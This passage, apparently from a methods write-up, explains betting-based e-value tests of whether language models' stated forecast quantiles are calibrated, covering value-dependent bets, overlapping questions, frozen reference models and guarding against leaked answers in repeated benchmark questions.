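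Whole-number answers cause less trouble here than in the regressions. The probability of exceeding a correct 95% quantile may be below 5% for a whole-number answer, but this only lowers the expected factor for the first bet. For the opposite bet, the examiner should count an outcome equal to the stated value as an exceedance, because the probability of reaching or exceeding a correct quantile is at least 5%.

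### Bets that depend on the stated value

So far the bets test only the overall rate of exceedances. To test whether the quantile is right given its own value, the examiner can choose the factors after seeing the forecast but before seeing the outcome. For a stated quantile at level τ, every fair bet has the form

factor = 1 + λ(X) · (1{Y > X} − (1 − τ)),

where λ(X) sets the size and direction of the bet and must be small enough to keep the factor from becoming negative. The factors 2.9 and 0.9 correspond to τ = 0.95 and λ = 2.

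In the shop example, sales exceeded the stated 90% quantile at 18% of the small shops, where it was 82, and at 2% of the large ones, where it was 980. These errors cancel, so a bet that ignores the stated value has no expected profit. An examiner who suspects that low stated quantiles are too low and high ones too high can bet on exceedances at 82 and against them at 980.

| Stated value | Factor after an exceedance | Factor otherwise | Average log growth |
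|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.029 |
| 980 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.051 |

The average growth over both kinds of shop is 0.040, so the stake should reach 20 after about 74 shops. The examiner can also bet on a curved pattern of errors that a straight line would miss, if they think of the pattern in advance or learn it from earlier questions.

When a model states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the examiner can make three bets on each question. The examiner can keep a separate stake for each level and reject when the average of the three stakes reaches 20. This works because the average of several e-values also has an expected value of at most 1, so it is an e-value however closely they are related. Multiplying the three bets' factors would be wrong because one outcome decides all three. If only the 95% quantile is wrong and the other two stakes are lost, its stake has to reach 60, which takes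 about 32 questions at a true rate of 20%.

Arnold and colleagues used their method to test whether outcomes at 22 German weather stations spread evenly over the forecasts' stated percentiles. They left autocalibration to future work, so bets that depend on the stated value are an adaptation of their method. Their results for wind gusts in Schwerin show the advantage over a pooled test. The forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards, yet outcomes looked evenly spread over the whole period of about five years. The stake stood above ten million at the end of 2011 but ended near zero. The early profit is still valid evidence, because the test compares 1/α with the highest value the stake ever reaches.

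In their simulations with 360 cases, these tests had about as much power as standard ones if the examiner could reject at any point. If the examiner looked only at the final stake, the tests rejected bad forecasts less often than the standard ones did.

### The stronger null hypothesis

The guarantee depends on a stricter null hypothesis than autocalibration. As Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, formulates it, the stated quantile must be right given all earlier forecasts and outcomes as well as its own value:

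P(Y_k ≤ X_k | X_1, …, X_k, Y_1, …, Y_{k−1}) = τ.

Bröcker adopts this version because it settles how successive cases may depend on each other, which autocalibration leaves open.

The two hypotheses are equivalent if the questions are independent, but not if exceedances come in runs. Suppose that, at every stated value, outcomes exceed a model's 95% quantile 20% of the time in one round out of four, chosen at random, and never in the others. The long-run rate is 5%, so the model is autocalibrated. If the examiner starts in a bad round, however, the stake will probably pass 20 within a few dozen questions. The probability of rejection is therefore at least about one in four, rather than one in twenty.

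A rejection can mean that a quantile is wrong on average or that it was wrong for a while. Either would matter to someone who relied on the model in a round when the quantile was wrong. However, the stronger hypothesis requires forecasts to use earlier outcomes, which a model without web access doesn't have, so the test is a little unfair to such a model.

### Questions that are still open

The stronger hypothesis also assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast, which is rarely true of news benchmarks. If a model answers 250 questions on the first day of the quarter, all the earlier questions are still open when it answers the last one. One event may then cause many exceedances at once, even if every forecast was correct given what the model could have known.

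Suppose two questions concern the same event, and their outcomes exceed the stated 95% quantiles either together or not at all. Each quantile is correct, but the expected product of the two factors is

0.05 × 2.9² + 0.95 × 0.9² = 1.19.

The bet is no longer fair. With three such questions, the stake has a 5% chance of jumping straight to 24, so this single event accounts for the entire allowed false-alarm rate.

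Arnold and colleagues split overlapping forecasts into sequences whose forecasts don't overlap. If a model forecasts a quantity every month, three months ahead, one sequence contains the forecasts from January, April, July and October, and the other two start in February and March. Within a sequence, every outcome is known before the next forecast, so the examiner can multiply the factors. The examiner then averages the three sequences' stakes.

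This has two drawbacks. Each stake grows from only a third of the forecasts, and the examiner needs a higher threshold to be able to stop at any time. For h sequences, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a threshold of e·log(h)/α, where e is about 2.718. With three sequences and α = 5%, the stake has to reach about 60 instead of 20.

If the model answers a whole round at once and the examiner assumes nothing about how the questions are related, the examiner can place only one bet per round. The examiner averages the factors of all 250 questions and multiplies the stake by the result. With factors of 2.9 for an exceedance and 0.9 otherwise, a true exceedance rate of 20% gives an average of 1.3, and the stake takes 12 rounds to reach 20. Bolder factors are safer here, because the share of exceedances in a whole round is usually fairly stable. With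 factors of 15.25 and 0.25, the average at the same rate is 3.25, and the stake reaches 20 in three rounds.

The examiner can often reasonably assume that unrelated questions have independent outcomes. The examiner can then average the factors within each cluster of questions about the same event and multiply these averages together. If the 250 questions form 100 clusters, one round allows 100 bets. The guarantee then depends on the clusters, so the examiner should define them before any outcomes are known.

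### A frozen model and repeated questions

None of these tests can show why forecasts became worse. If a new version of the model answers a new set of questions, either change could be the cause. Arnold and colleagues note that forecasters keep improving their models, which systematically changes how their forecasts perform.

The examiner can separate the causes by testing an old model alongside the current one and repeating some types of question in every round. The old model must keep the same weights, prompt, settings and tools throughout. This is easiest if its weights can be downloaded, because the examiner can then store a copy. A company may change or withdraw a model that it hosts. The repeated questions need to have a new answer each time, as questions about next month's inflation rate or next week's number of air passengers do.

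Suppose that in the first round outcomes exceeded the frozen model's 95% quantile on 5% of the repeated types of question. A later round gives these rates:

| | Repeated question types | New question types |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 9% | 14% |
| Current model | 6% | 10% |

The frozen model's rise from 5% to 9% means that either the quantities became harder to forecast or the model's knowledge became out of date, since the model and the types of question stayed the same. Putting the latest figures in the prompt would reduce the effect of outdated knowledge. The difference between 9% and 14% comes from the types of question, and the difference between 9% and 6% comes from the model, since both models answered the same questions.

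These conclusions need a lot of data. With 250 independent questions in each group, the rise from 5% to 9% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the two models is more precise because a surprising outcome usually affects both of them.

Repeating questions also makes the record more like the data that Fosten and colleagues designed their test for. Each type of question becomes a time series, so the examiner can fit a line to each one and resample the same periods from every series in the bootstrap. But asking 50 questions monthly provides only 12 periods a year, which is far too few for blocks of four months. Asking them weekly would provide 52 periods. The results would also apply only to those 50 types of question, and users may ask about quite different things.

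An examiner can check whether a model has changed by asking it the same survey questions in every round and comparing the stated quantiles. If the quantiles move by more than they normally vary between requests, something in the model or the system around it has changed. This check works even with questions whose answers never change, and it doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

Repeated questions, however, risk testing models on leaked answers. The outcomes of a resolved round can enter the training data of later models, so the examiner must never test a new model on old outcomes. Even with new outcomes, a developer could train a model on the published question types, which would make its intervals better on those questions than on others. The frozen model cannot learn this way, but if it has a search tool, it could look up any answer that was already public. The examiner can limit these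 risks by keeping some question types secret and recording every forecast before its outcome exists. If a new model does much better on the published types than on the secret ones, and the frozen model does not, the new model has probably learned from the published questions.
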